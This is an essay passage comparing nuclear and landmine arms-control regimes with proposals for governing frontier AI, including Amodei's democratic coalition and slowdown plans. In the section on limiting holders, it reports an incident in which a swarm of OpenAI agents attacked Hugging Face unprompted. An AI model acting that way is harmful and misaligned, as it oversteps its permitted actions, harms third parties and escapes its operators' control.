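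Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and would work out enforcement afterwards. The Soviet government objected that under Baruch's timetable it would open its territory and give up any program of its own while the Americans still had bombs. Even if the Americans later destroyed their bombs, they would still know how to make more. In 1946 the United States could also count on a majority in the United Nations, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection. An authority that owned atomic plants would have given that majority a say in the Soviet economy. On July 1, about two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll.

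Stalin might have refused any plan, since he had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945. The Americans were no more trusting, and Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. That December the United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

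Most of the governments on the commission therefore consented to American stewardship, but the Soviet Union refused. It was the member most able to build its own bomb, so its consent mattered most. It refused largely because the United States would have to meet its own obligations only after it was satisfied that everyone else had complied. Even if Stalin would have refused any plan, this sequence made his refusal easier to defend.

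### Amodei's coalition and its lead

Amodei has made the fullest recent case that democracies should be the stewards of AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a January essay in which he calls for "guardrails for everyone, even as we empower 'good' actors" to keep bad ones in check. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* turned this into a policy proposal. He expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, so that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies, then admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei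 would ideally like the whole world to join, but he also wants to make the disadvantages of staying outside clear.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) added a plan for slowing AI progress. Independent evaluators would first work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

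The coalition and the slowdown depend on the same lead. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei believes democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. If they slow by more, China passes them, and he expects Chinese developers to take risks that American developers are carefully preventing. He had earlier told ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, that if the two countries were level, almost nothing would stop both from pushing on. In his view, only the leader can be cautious, so he wants a responsible actor to lead.

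#### Few holders

The commentary *America First* contends that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow AI progress by itself. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* disputes Amodei's idea of a world in which the United States alone has very advanced AI. It argues that export controls have slowed China but only postpone the day when it has very powerful AI, even if American systems remain better. Other countries' inability to build frontier models is also partly a result of policy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If a state cannot build frontier models because others withhold the chips, that does not mean it has agreed to let only them build the technology.

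#### Less risk

Amodei's strongest point is that a side with a lead can stop to test its systems. But his coalition would not necessarily reduce the number of countries able to build such systems, since members would share chips freely. Amodei also wants one side to stay ahead, whereas Bull's great powers keep a balance. The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, which relies on rival powers deterring one another, is closer to Bull. Bauschard cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt their work before the lead became permanent.

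Limiting the number of holders does more to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control, because even the most trusted holder can lose control. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He adds that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that describe themselves as careful.

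#### Duties

Anthropic has taken on some duties without waiting for a law. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outside evaluators could catch the company breaking its own rules, so their involvement is worth more than a statement of values. But Anthropic would still judge for itself whether to stop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to go public.

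In Bull's theory, great powers earn their privileges through what they do for the society of states. Chhabra told the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". That is an ordinary thing for an American company to tell American senators, but it describes a duty to one country. A company also cannot accept duties to the society of states on its government's behalf, and President Trump has refused to slow down.

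#### Consent

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) observes that developing countries appear in the June essay only as recipients of benefits the coalition might share. Many of them are badly exposed to the biological and cyber dangers Amodei describes, because their hospitals and computer networks have little spare capacity. Ryan argues that people who must comply with rules should have some part in writing them. He also argues that inspectors need to see where the risks are, and that a closed group cannot ensure this. He concedes that verification is hard even with wide participation. Amodei would answer that every country keeps authority over its own affairs and may join when it meets the standards. But the founders would write those standards, as the European powers wrote theirs in the nineteenth century.

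China's consent matters most, as the Soviet Union's did in 1946, and the terms proposed to China are worse in one respect. Baruch's authority would have included the Soviet Union from the start, whereas Amodei would seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Kendra Schaefer, on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk*, says that China takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Falcucci's reader's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study did not test political leaders, but democratic leaders would need public support for such a deal.

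Allies and neutral states have also experienced this arrangement. Rohit Saxena and Nidhi Singh, researchers writing in The New Indian Express, point out that Anthropic cut off access to its Fable 5 model for users outside the United States after a US export-control directive. Amodei objected that the government had not followed a transparent and fair legal process. Saxena and Singh answer that he had asked for the power to block models and should not be surprised that somebody used it. They are wrong, however, that India is still subject to the AI diffusion framework, an American licensing scheme for chips that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025.

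Saxena and Singh want India to remember its nuclear history. India denounced the NPT as "nuclear apartheid", endured decades of restrictions on technology and built the bomb anyway. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers granted it an exemption that opened civilian nuclear trade. Saxena and Singh advise India to make itself indispensable to the AI industry before negotiating global rules, and do not call for it to reject them.

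## Stigma turned against great powers

When India accused the states that run the nuclear order of "nuclear apartheid," it used the name of the system that had made South Africa an outcast. The third view of unequal taboos starts from cases like this, in which weaker states turn the language of stigma against great powers. Strong governments that call a weapon barbaric, or warn that it could end civilization in the wrong hands, cannot stop others from using the same words against them. Arab delegates in Paris in 1989 tried to extend the condemnation of poison gas to nuclear arsenals and failed. The states behind the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons for every party, got further.

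### How a stigmatized state responds

Adler-Nissen describes three ways a disgraced state can cope. In the first, stigma recognition, it accepts the judgment and tries to live it down. Her example is Germany after the Second World War. West Germany agreed in 1952 to pay reparations to Israel, and in 1970 its chancellor, Willy Brandt, knelt at the memorial to the Warsaw Ghetto.

In stigma rejection, a stigmatized state denies that it is deviant. In February 2000 the far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government, and the other fourteen members of the European Union cut back their diplomatic contacts with Vienna. Austria insisted that it was a normal democracy. Three outside experts largely agreed, and the fourteen dropped their measures that September. The next year Italy, a much larger member, brought the successor to its neo-fascist party into government, and the other members took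 no comparable measures.

In counter-stigmatization, a state takes pride in the label and claims to be better than its accusers, as Cuba has done under the American embargo. In 1992, 59 governments voted for Cuba's resolution against the embargo in the UN General Assembly, and 71 abstained. By 2013, 188 voted for it and only the United States and Israel voted against. Adler-Nissen argues that because states disagree about what normal conduct is, an attempt to impose stigma can backfire and make the accuser look deviant. Cuba achieved this against the strongest state in the world, but the votes did not end the embargo. In 2025, after American lobbying, the number of votes for the resolution fell to 165.

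### A treaty without the nuclear powers

The campaign for the TPNW began by moving nuclear diplomacy away from its usual subjects, deterrence and the balance of forces, on which the nuclear powers could claim to be the experts. In March 2013 Norway invited governments to Oslo to discuss what a nuclear explosion does to people and whether anyone could help the survivors, questions on which doctors and the Red Cross had more authority than generals. Representatives of 127 governments came, but the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT jointly stayed away. Mexico held a second conference in February 2014. The United States and Britain attended the third, which Austria held in Vienna that December. There Austria pledged to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons, and more than 120 governments eventually endorsed the pledge.

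The organizers then had to decide whether a disarmament treaty was worth making without the states that had the weapons. The usual forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus, so any nuclear power there can block a text. The conference has produced no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. The General Assembly decides by vote instead, and in October 2016 one of its committees voted 123 to 38 to open negotiations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favor.

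Considine, a scholar of nuclear politics, explains why supporters went ahead even though they knew that the nuclear-armed states and their allies would not join at first. They expected a norm against possessing the weapons to grow stronger with each state that joined. This norm is much more ambitious than the taboo on use whose history Tannenwald traced, because it condemns a country merely for having nuclear weapons. The essay *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* calls the result a "daring act of self-empowerment" by the nuclear have-nots.

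When negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons opened in March 2017, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, protested outside the hall with British, French and other diplomats. She asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban. On July 7, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not host another country's nuclear weapons or help anyone else with a forbidden activity. A nuclear-armed state may join if it destroys its arsenal first or accepts a deadline to destroy it. The treaty took effect on January 22, 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification.

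The nuclear powers responded much as Austria had in 2000, by denying that they had done anything deviant. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join. In October 2018 Russia and China joined them in stating that none of the five would sign the treaty and that it did not contribute to customary international law. A state that keeps objecting while a customary rule forms can later claim that the rule does not bind it, so the five had a legal reason to object whether or not they felt ashamed.

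### The first Review Conference

The treaty has gained members slowly. The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* listed 73 parties in February 2025. There were 75 when the first Review Conference opened in New York on November 30, 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Another 26 states had signed without ratifying, according to the same article. Together these are about half the world's states. They include none of the nine nuclear-armed states, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026).

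South Africa presided, and its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, says in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) that no other country has developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them. This gives South Africa, a former pariah, unusual standing to criticize the great powers, because it gave up weapons it actually had. The history is more complicated than Lamola's version, because the white government that scrapped the bombs also had reason not to leave them to a successor led by Nelson Mandela's party.

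Melissa Parke, who runs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), directly attacked the idea of special responsibilities when she told the conference that nobody can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly. The Astana Times reports that at a meeting of the parties in March 2025, she quoted the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who called nuclear deterrence "the ultimate form of terrorism". Great powers normally use the word "terrorism" for small armed groups and the governments that shelter them. The parties' declaration at that meeting was more restrained, but MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) calls it the strongest condemnation of deterrence any multinational forum had issued.

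According to VietnamPlus, delegates in New York discussed how to verify disarmament, help victims of nuclear tests and recruit more members, and some raised the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. They planned to finish with an action plan for the next five years. On the morning of December 4, the last scheduled day, they were still in session, and ICAN had not announced an outcome.

### What the nuclear powers gave up

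None of the nine nuclear-armed states has visibly gone without weapons it wanted because of the treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that they had about 14,900 warheads in January 2017. By January 2025 they had 12,241, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The total fell mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. Over the same years, China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads to about 600, by SIPRI's count. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in 2021. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, three months before the NPT review conference failed.

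Nuclear doctrine has mostly moved the wrong way too. Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons in November 2024, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said at the Review Conference that the weapons are increasingly prominent in security doctrines. Supporters of the treaty can point to one gain in language. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". That November the leaders' declaration of the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons inadmissible. The treaty may have helped make this wording acceptable, but the war in Ukraine had already given India and China strong reasons of their own to want it. The G20 also did not say that possessing the weapons was wrong.

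Spending on nuclear weapons also rose. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $73 billion in 2019 and about $100 billion in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Some investors have withdrawn. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced six months after the 2017 vote that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapon makers. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 287 financial institutions with substantial stakes in such companies in early 2024 and 260 a year later. But the value of the shares and bonds these institutions held rose from about $477 billion to about $514 billion. Divestment may have hurt the companies' reputations, but it did not leave them short of capital.

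The treaty has put more pressure on countries that have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's. Sweden voted for the text in 2017. The American defense secretary, James Mattis, reportedly warned that signing would damage military cooperation, and in 2019 Sweden decided not to sign. Germany, Norway and Belgium, all NATO members, sent observers to the parties' meeting in 2023 but stayed away in 2025. Germany, which stores American warheads and trains to deliver them, declined again in 2026, although ICAN and 37 other groups had asked it to go. The Foreign Office said that the treaty conflicts with Germany's NATO obligations and that Russia's war shows nuclear deterrence is indispensable, according to Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland nimmt nicht an Atomwaffenverbotskonferenz teil*.

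A commentary from the European Leadership Network argues that the nuclear powers' hostility is a sign that the treaty matters, since they would have little reason to fight a ban that could have no effect. Its example is a letter from October 2016, later leaked, in which the United States pressed its NATO allies to stay out of the negotiations. The letter is good evidence that American officials expected the ban to harm their interests. But they feared that allies would stop cooperating with nuclear deterrence, and most of the allies then did as they were asked. A great power has little need to change its own behavior if the pressure from a stigma falls on its allies and it can keep them cooperating.

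Supporters can fairly reply that nine years is a short time. The Geneva Protocol was almost seventy years old when states agreed to give up their chemical weapons. But if a norm strengthens as more states join, there should be some sign of it along the way. So far the number of parties has risen, but the nuclear-armed states have barely changed their behavior in response.

### Turning Americans against a treaty

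Democratic governments also have to answer to their citizens, and the US government has a good deal of influence over what its citizens think. Political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons describes in the Belfer Center's *Superpower Norm Suppression* how the United States has often tried since the Cold War to keep new norms out of treaties. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested whether such efforts work on the American public, which largely favors disarmament.

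A survey of 1,219 Americans compared the effects of different messages against the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Some messages used the US government's criticisms, for example that the treaty would harm security or weaken existing institutions. Others described what people in the respondents' social groups thought. Both kinds moved opinion against the treaty, and the government's arguments had the largest effect. None of the messages changed attitudes toward nuclear weapons themselves very much.

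Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reanalyzed the data and reproduced the main result. They found no coding errors that would undermine it, but they did find that the messages affected men and women differently. Herzog and colleagues welcomed the comment and called this difference its most interesting finding. Neither analysis shows how long the effect lasts, because respondents answered soon after reading a message, without the months of argument that a real campaign would bring.

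The result is a problem for the hope that public dread could substitute for a treaty. Americans continued to dislike nuclear weapons even as they turned against a particular plan to ban them. They could respond to superintelligence the same way, fearing the technology but opposing a ban once their government told them that China would cheat.

### Does stigma work only on democracies?

Critics of the TPNW often argue that it can embarrass only democracies. ICAN can lobby members of parliament in London or a Dutch pension fund, but it has no comparable way to organize voters in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If disgrace works through elections and a free press, a successful campaign would leave the weapons with the governments least open to criticism. Opponents of a stigma on superintelligence could make the same argument. Americans can picket an AI company's offices and sue it, while Chinese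 citizens who tried to organize against their country's AI program would take a serious risk.

Other states are an audience, as well as citizens. Authoritarian governments also want standing among other states, which is why Iraq denied using gas and Cuba brings its resolution to the General Assembly every year. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a thesis on Russia and the West from the Cold War to the annexation of Crimea, examines how Russia manages stigma over several norms, including democracy. It adds evasion to Adler-Nissen's three strategies.

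The most relevant case is from 2022, when American officials worried that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Xi Jinping and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, expressed concern about nuclear use, and William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in December that he thought this was affecting the Russians. Russia depended on trade with China and India, so it may have worried more about losing that trade than about its reputation. Either way, foreign governments could press Moscow without relying on Russian voters.

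China's response to the TPNW suggests a limit to what stigma can do. China likes to speak for developing countries, most of which wanted the ban, and in 2016 it abstained when five other nuclear-armed states voted against negotiating the treaty. Two years later, after the treaty had been written, it joined the other great powers in rejecting it. Concern for its reputation may have led China to abstain, but it did not lead China to give up any warheads. Britain, France and the United States have not disarmed under pressure from their voters either, so the critics overestimate how much stigma has affected democracies.

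### The landmine withdrawals

The TPNW's supporters modeled much of their method on the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel landmines. Smaller states and campaigners wrote the convention outside the usual UN forums, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. For a long time it was the best evidence that a ban could influence a great power that hadn't joined it. The United States used almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 it restricted their use to the Korean Peninsula. Later administrations loosened and tightened that policy again. Russia had laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since invading in 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines.

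In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the convention, saying that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five countries border Russia, and their parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities. The withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the convention. The convention has no provision for suspension, and a state cannot complete its withdrawal during a war.

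Finland hesitated for years to join the mine ban because it wanted mines to defend its long border, but it joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. This comes closer to real restraint than anything the nuclear powers have done under the TPNW, and it came from a small democracy next to Russia, a great power that had given up nothing. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finns could reasonably conclude that the ban had disarmed them but not the country they needed to defend against.

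Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the convention and criticized Finland for leaving, arguing that each departure weakens the stigma. So the threat did not make leaving inevitable. About 160 states remain members, but most of them do not border Russia, and the states that left were those for which the promise not to use mines had become hard to keep.

No state has left the TPNW, but its members have mostly not faced such a choice. Nearly all had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so joining the ban required few of them to give up anything new. A ban on superintelligence that began without the United States and China would look similar at first, since most of its members could not build the system they were renouncing. The ban would come under strain if one of the two great powers seemed close to a decisive advantage. Finland can start making mines again,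 but few middle powers could train a frontier model on their own, so they would be more likely to break with the ban by hosting a great power's data centers or relying on its AI for their defense, as Germany relies on American warheads.

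## The two tiers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The mine ban that some Finns resented at least offered Russia the same terms as Finland, but the NPT treats its parties unequally. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while the others renounce them in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Nearly every government has accepted these terms, so the NPT is the best available test of whether strong states keep their side of an openly unequal bargain.

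The three views of unequal taboos predict different things about the treaty. If taboos separate "civilized" states from the rest, the upper tier should consist of states with the right culture and reputation, and they should excuse in friends what they punish in outcasts. If great powers hold special responsibilities, other states should accept the inequality while the five recognized nuclear powers meet them, and cooperate less when they don't. If weaker states can use stigma against great powers, they should be able to use the disarmament promise to shame the five into reducing their arsenals. A realist would expect the treaty to work wherever the strongest states care to enforce it, whether or not anyone disarms.

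### How a state qualifies

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after that date, so no state could qualify by rushing a test.

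This rule fits the civilizational view badly. In January 1967 China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution and its government did not hold China's seat at the United Nations, but it qualified because it had exploded a bomb in 1964. Neither China nor France joined the treaty until 1992, so for more than twenty years the treaty gave them a status they had not asked for. The rule also fits badly with the idea of special responsibilities, since none of the five had to show that it was careful or that others trusted it.

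A state that first exploded a nuclear weapon after the cut-off date cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty unless the definition is amended. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block an amendment. The cut-off was clear because nuclear explosions are hard to hide. A treaty on superintelligence would have no equally obvious event on which to base a cut-off.

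Some governments objected from the start. In the 1968 vote on the treaty, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it and 21 governments abstained, including India, France, Brazil and Argentina, according to the IAEA's record. South Africa voted in favor but did not join until 1991, after it had scrapped its bombs.

### What each class promised

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and may not help a non-nuclear state make them. They may help one another, so the United States can share warhead designs with Britain, as it has since 1958. NATO says the treaty allows the American bombs in Germany because American forces keep control of them in peacetime, but many non-aligned governments disagree.

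In Article II, the non-nuclear states make the matching promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Article III requires each of these states to let the IAEA verify that nuclear material in all its peaceful activities is not diverted to weapons. They have 180 days to begin negotiating an inspection agreement and another eighteen months to bring it into force. The treaty does not require such inspections of the five nuclear-weapon states, though all of them have voluntarily opened some civilian plants.

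Article IV was meant to make giving up nuclear weapons worthwhile. It recognizes an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination" and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, with particular regard for developing countries. But the right holds only in conformity with Articles I and II, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. The treaty doesn't mention enrichment, which Iran says the right includes and American governments have often said it doesn't. Since the 1970s the main suppliers have also restricted sales of enrichment equipment. The five nuclear-weapon states and the other suppliers have kept much of the Article IV promise by providing reactors, fuel, and help with medicine and farming, but they decide among themselves which technology is too dangerous to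 share.

The disarmament promise in Article VI is the treaty's vaguest. Each party, not only the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for nuclear disarmament and provides for no inspections to verify it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states must conclude such negotiations as well as hold them, but its opinion was not binding. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, later sued Britain, India and Pakistan for failing to negotiate. The court dismissed all three cases in 2016 without ruling on the merits, the British one on its president's casting vote.

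The record on Article VI is mixed. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, and New START, the American-Russian treaty, cites Article VI in its preamble. But the two countries made most of these cuts as the Cold War ended, when they had their own reasons to want them, and they never negotiated to give up the rest.

### What the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995

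Article X gave the treaty an initial term of twenty-five years from its entry into force in 1970, after which a majority of the parties could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Non-nuclear states made up far more than a majority, so they could have renewed the treaty for, say, ten years and made the next renewal depend on disarmament.

On May 11, 1995, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states agreed to stronger reviews every five years and to a list of principles that called for a nuclear test ban by 1996. The conference also adopted a resolution in favor of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

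States finished the test ban in 1996 as planned, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has not ratified it, and it has never come into force. The Middle East zone does not exist either. *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (The Astana Times, 2026) recounts that the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps toward disarmament in 2000 and on a 64-point plan in 2010. One of the thirteen steps was to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, but the United States announced in 2001 that it was leaving that treaty.

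The non-nuclear states gave up the threat to let the treaty lapse when they agreed in 1995 to make it permanent, but that threat was probably weaker than it looks. If the NPT had expired, the United States and Russia would still have had their arsenals, while Argentina would have had to worry about Brazil and South Korea about Japan. Many non-nuclear governments wanted permanence mainly because it bound their neighbors. Still, a renewal date would have forced the five recognized nuclear powers to justify their conduct to states that could refuse to renew. Since 1995, the non-nuclear states' remaining options have been to refuse tighter inspections, block a conference document or withdraw. Withdrawal requires only three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind it, but other countries would see it as a sign that the departing state may be about to build a bomb. Countries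 asked to accept a lower rank under a treaty on superintelligence would do well to insist on an expiry date.

### India outside and then inside

India did not join the NPT in 1968, and in 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their restrictions, and a 1978 American law cut off fuel to countries that would not open all their nuclear plants to inspectors. The suppliers' group adopted the same condition in 1992.

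The restrictions spread beyond nuclear equipment. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted and allowed it a weaker one for weather forecasting. By 1991 Indian engineers had built their own supercomputer, PARAM. Washington also pressed Russia not to give India the technology for a rocket engine. The nuclear restrictions hurt India's power stations, which ran short of uranium in the 2000s, more than its weapons program. In May 1998 India tested five more devices and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state.

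That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister himself, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that the indefinite extension of 1995 had made the division between nuclear haves and have-nots permanent, and that India could not be expected to live with it beside a nuclear-armed China. If deterrence worked for Western countries, he asked, why would it not work for India? He said that India would accept either global disarmament or equal security for all. Until disarmament came, equal security meant an Indian bomb, so India was protesting against the division while also seeking a place among the nuclear haves.

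The UN Security Council, whose permanent members are the same five states, condemned the tests in June 1998 and told India and Pakistan to stop their weapons programs. The United States imposed sanctions on both, but lifted most of them in 2001. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would open full civilian nuclear trade. Their statement described India as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology."

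American law and the suppliers' rules both forbade this trade, so the United States changed its law and asked the suppliers for an exception. The group's 45 members decided by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for firmer conditions. They gave way on September 6, 2008, after the United States lobbied heavily and India reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium on testing. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, but it did not join the NPT or agree to stop making bomb material. In effect, it gained the access to civilian nuclear trade that Article IV promises without giving up nuclear weapons as Article II requires.

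Defenders of the exception could point to India's conduct. It had not tested again, and it had kept its weapons technology to itself, whereas the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan asked for a similar deal and did not get one. But India had also avoided selling bomb technology in the decades when suppliers were punishing it. The larger changes were that its economy had grown and the United States wanted a counterweight to China. A civilizational critic would note that India was called "responsible" soon after these changes. Since 2016, China has blocked India from full membership of the suppliers' group, arguing that members should belong to the NPT. The legal argument is respectable, but China itself sells reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty.

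Other governments could learn from this that a country can benefit from defiance if it is large, useful to Washington and has never signed the treaty. Few countries meet those conditions. North Korea, which joined the NPT, cheated and left, has been under UN sanctions since its first test in 2006. No other party has left to follow India's route, and Brazil, which had complained about the treaty for thirty years, joined it four months after the 1998 tests. The exception did more harm by weakening the idea that the treaty is a bargain. Non-nuclear members had accepted inspection of all their plants in exchange for nuclear trade, and then saw the suppliers offer the same trade to a nuclear-armed outsider with less inspection.

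### Does the treaty prevent proliferation?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that only North Korea has withdrawn from the NPT, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

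It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the treaty. A companion essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, counts thirteen statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The main difficulty is that states choose whether to join. A government that never wanted the bomb loses nothing by signing, so its later restraint is not evidence that the treaty worked. Another may want the bomb but sign under pressure from allies, then find that inspectors make a secret program too risky. A third may inherit the treaty from its predecessors and regret it. All three have reason to claim they never wanted nuclear weapons, and researchers cannot tell them apart from the data. Governments also hide their weapons programs, so scholars disagree even about which countries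 had one and when it began.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then paired country-years that were similar on this and other measures but differed in whether the country had joined. From these pairs, they estimated that the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. The result holds only if the pairs really were alike, and a government that secretly wanted the bomb would keep that out of the data. CSIS nonetheless calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, because the study's tests suggest that an unmeasured factor would have to be very large to reverse the finding.

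Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, ask who enforces the treaty. They use game theory to combine two common accounts of it. In one, the NPT is a grand bargain, in which most states willingly give up the bomb because they prefer a world where their neighbors do too. In the other, it is a cartel of superpowers protecting their monopoly. They argue that neither account is enough on its own. A few states want the bomb whatever others do, and if they get it, their neighbors will reconsider, so the superpowers have to coerce them. But coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply without being coerced.

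The superpowers also have to act together. If the United States stopped West Germany from building a bomb while the Soviet Union let its own allies build them, the American effort would have given the Soviet Union an advantage. Coe and Vaynman attribute the decision to collude to each superpower's experience with a newly nuclear ally, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. They support this argument with records of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and they conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced proliferation.

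In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their account of the superpowers' motives. He thinks the Soviet Union was mainly worried about West Germany, and that once each superpower could devastate the other, both had to stabilize Europe. If he is right, the superpowers still colluded, but for a different reason. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asks whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did, since the model assumes two superpowers. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* gives a related reason to doubt that it would, arguing that suppliers of nuclear technology find it harder to hold a cartel together when great powers compete more intensely.

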